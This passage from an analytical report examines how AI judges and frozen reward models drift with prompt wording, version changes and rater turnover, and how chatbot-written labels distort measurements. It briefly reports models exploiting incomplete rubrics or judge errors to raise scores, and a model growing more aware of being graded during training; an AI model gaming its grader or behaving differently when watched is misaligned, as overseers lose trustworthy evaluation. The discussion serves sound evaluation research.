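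An AI judge's labels also depend on its prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) lists sensitivity to wording among the main sources of unreliability. When Sunkavalli reworded the scoring instructions, the ranking of judges from harshest to most lenient barely changed for essays in Portuguese but changed considerably for essays in English. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that a judge often scores one answer higher and then picks the other in a direct comparison. A lab that switches from comparing pairs to scoring with checklists may therefore change its labels even if it keeps the same judge.

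### Replacing the judge is turnover too

A provider can retire a hosted model at any time. Sunkavalli lost access to one judge partway through the study, and Ayyagari had to drop a planned comparison because the platform had withdrawn an older Gemini model. Replacing an AI judge is a more drastic change for the labels than most turnover among human raters, because the new model takes over all the work at once.

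Changing the version of an AI judge can change its verdicts substantially. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), earlier and later versions of two models reviewed the same scientific papers. The share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points between the Claude Opus versions and 53 between the Gemini versions. Running the same version again changed the verdict on at most five papers. In Sunkavalli's study, all five version changes shifted the scores, by up to 133 points out of 1,000.

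These figures overstate the risk to preference labels, because a judge's overall harshness cancels out when it compares two answers, as a human rater's does. A change in how the judge ranks answers matters more. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) replaced three judges with newer versions from the same families and had them score research proposals. Between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were different after the switch. The ranking also changes when the same version scores the proposals again, and switching versions added 12 to 35 percentage points to that background rate.

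The newer Qwen judge was more lenient than the older one, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote a different explanation for each. It worked normally on code reviews, and rewording the prompt restored some variety in its proposal scores.

Zhang and Yang propose about 200 trial judgments on fixed items before a new judge takes over. The result determines what to do next.

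| Result on the fixed items | What to do |
|---|---|
| Most items get the same score, or good and bad items are barely distinguishable | Don't use the new judge |
| Items change places more than when the same judge scores them twice | Rescore the old items or keep the old judge |
| The average moves but the order holds | Adjust the scores |

Sunkavalli needed only 20 essays to detect four of the five version changes, and about 100 to detect the smallest. They set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, so the test still needs a trial elsewhere.

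A lab could use a panel of different models as judges so that it never replaces all of them at once, but the panel would add little if the models tended to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found this problem with repeated samples from a single judge, which add little when their errors are correlated.

### What a frozen judge can't correct

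A frozen reward model repeats the errors of the cohort that trained it. If those raters were too impressed by dense answers full of references, the model will keep rewarding such answers. New raters might notice the mistake, but the model can't learn from them. It resembles James March's simulated organization with no turnover, which stops improving once everyone shares the same beliefs. It also can't follow a guideline revision until the lab retrains it. A judge that works from a written document can follow new text immediately, although its unstated preferences stay the same.

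The stored standard also becomes less reliable as the main model changes. Suppose answers differ in real quality with a standard deviation of $\sigma_q$, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$. If both follow a bell curve and are independent, then among answers with unusually high scores, the share of the score advantage that reflects real quality is

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

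If $\sigma_q$ is 2 and $\sigma_e$ is 1, 80% of the advantage is real. As the model improves, its answers become more alike in quality, so $\sigma_q$ falls. If it falls to 1, only half of the advantage is real. If the new answers are also unlike those the judge learned from and the judge's errors double in size, the real share falls to 20%, and training would mostly reward the judge's mistakes.

Checklists have the same weakness. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that models can exploit incomplete rubrics or the judge's mistakes to raise their scores without improving their answers. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 reports that, in coding tasks, the model's awareness of being graded increased during training and was lower in ordinary use. A standard that stays fixed for many rounds gives the model more time to learn what the grader rewards.

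### When raters use AI themselves

Some labels that labs count as human may already come from a model. Cox reported in September 2026 that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed multiple contractors for using AI on their tasks. One contractor said "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught." Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said its contracts prohibit this and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it.

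It is difficult to catch people who use AI to do their work. An internal document tells reviewers not to use AI detection tools, because the tools are unreliable, and not to use AI in their own reviews. Reviewers instead look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Those signs are easier to spot in written explanations than in a preference label, which may be a single click.

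Time pressure is one reason to cheat. A retail expert working for Mercor said in an article on 凤凰网 that she turned to chatbots after the limit for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She was writing difficult prompts, not comparing answers, but raters whose limit falls from 30 minutes to 15 face a similar temptation.

Nobody has published the share of preference labels that come from chatbots. If it is large, it could make a team's standard look much more stable than it is. Suppose a chatbot supplies 60% of the labels in both March and September and always makes the same choices. If the raters' own rate of choosing the blunt answer falls by 20 points, the overall rate falls by only

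$$0.4 \times 20 = 8 \text{ points}$$

Turnover would look harmless, because a newcomer who pastes pairs into the same chatbot as their predecessor would produce much the same labels. Anchor items would not reveal the problem either, because the chatbot would judge the old pairs as it did before. When the chatbot's developer releases a new version, labels from several vendors could all shift in the same week without any change of staff.

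It would also flatter AI judges. Suppose people really agree with a lab's judge on 70% of pairs, but 30% of the supposedly human labels come from a similar model that agrees with it 95% of the time. Measured agreement is then

$$0.7 \times 70\% + 0.3 \times 95\% = 77.5\%$$

To check for this, a lab could have a small group label pairs under supervision, then mix the pairs on which the group and popular chatbots disagree into ordinary batches. Raters who match the chatbots unusually often would be worth investigating, though some will simply prefer the same responses.

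Human raters can also give unreliable labels. A contractor who has worked for several AI companies told Cox that they sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose, to sabotage the models' training, and otherwise chose at random. An AI judge would not do this, and it could help a lab find people who do.

### Using a frozen judge as a reference

A frozen judge is more useful for finding disagreements than for settling them. Guo and Wolfe already check their rubrics this way. People label invented answers as compliant or not, and the researchers compare those labels with the grader's verdicts. When the two differ, someone reviews the case to see whether the rubric, the grader or the human label was wrong. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* also mentions a proposal to flag scientific reviews for escalation when a reviewer's score is far from a model's.

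In a labeling project, the direction of the disagreements could show drift. Suppose raters judge 5,000 pairs of blunt and soft answers each month and disagree with a frozen judge on 1,250 of them. In March, they chose the blunt answer in half the disagreements. In September, they chose the soft answer in 725 and the blunt one in 525. Compared with the judge, the raters have moved four percentage points toward soft answers. If the labels are independent, chance would almost never produce a difference this large.

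The raters may have changed, or the judge may be misjudging a new style of answer. The anchor items described earlier can help separate these explanations. Anchors alone could show that the raters have changed, but the frozen judge can check each new pair for a fraction of a cent and show the lab where to look.

Reviewing all 1,250 disagreements would cost about $4,700 in raters' wages. The lab could start with those where the judge scored one answer at least three points above the other, since these are the most likely to be clear mistakes. But a pair like the cover letter, where 70% of raters prefer one answer, has a gap of only about 0.85 points, so reviewers would also need a random sample of the close cases. They would also need some pairs on which the raters and the judge agree, since both may be overrating dense answers. Reviewers should decide on each pair before they see either verdict,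 then add the hard cases and their reasons to the case library.

The lab should not train the main model against this judge. Training would push the model toward answers that exploit the judge's errors, and the judge would then be a poor reference for those answers. The lab can train a separate reward model on new labels and revised guidelines, and keep the judge as it was in March.
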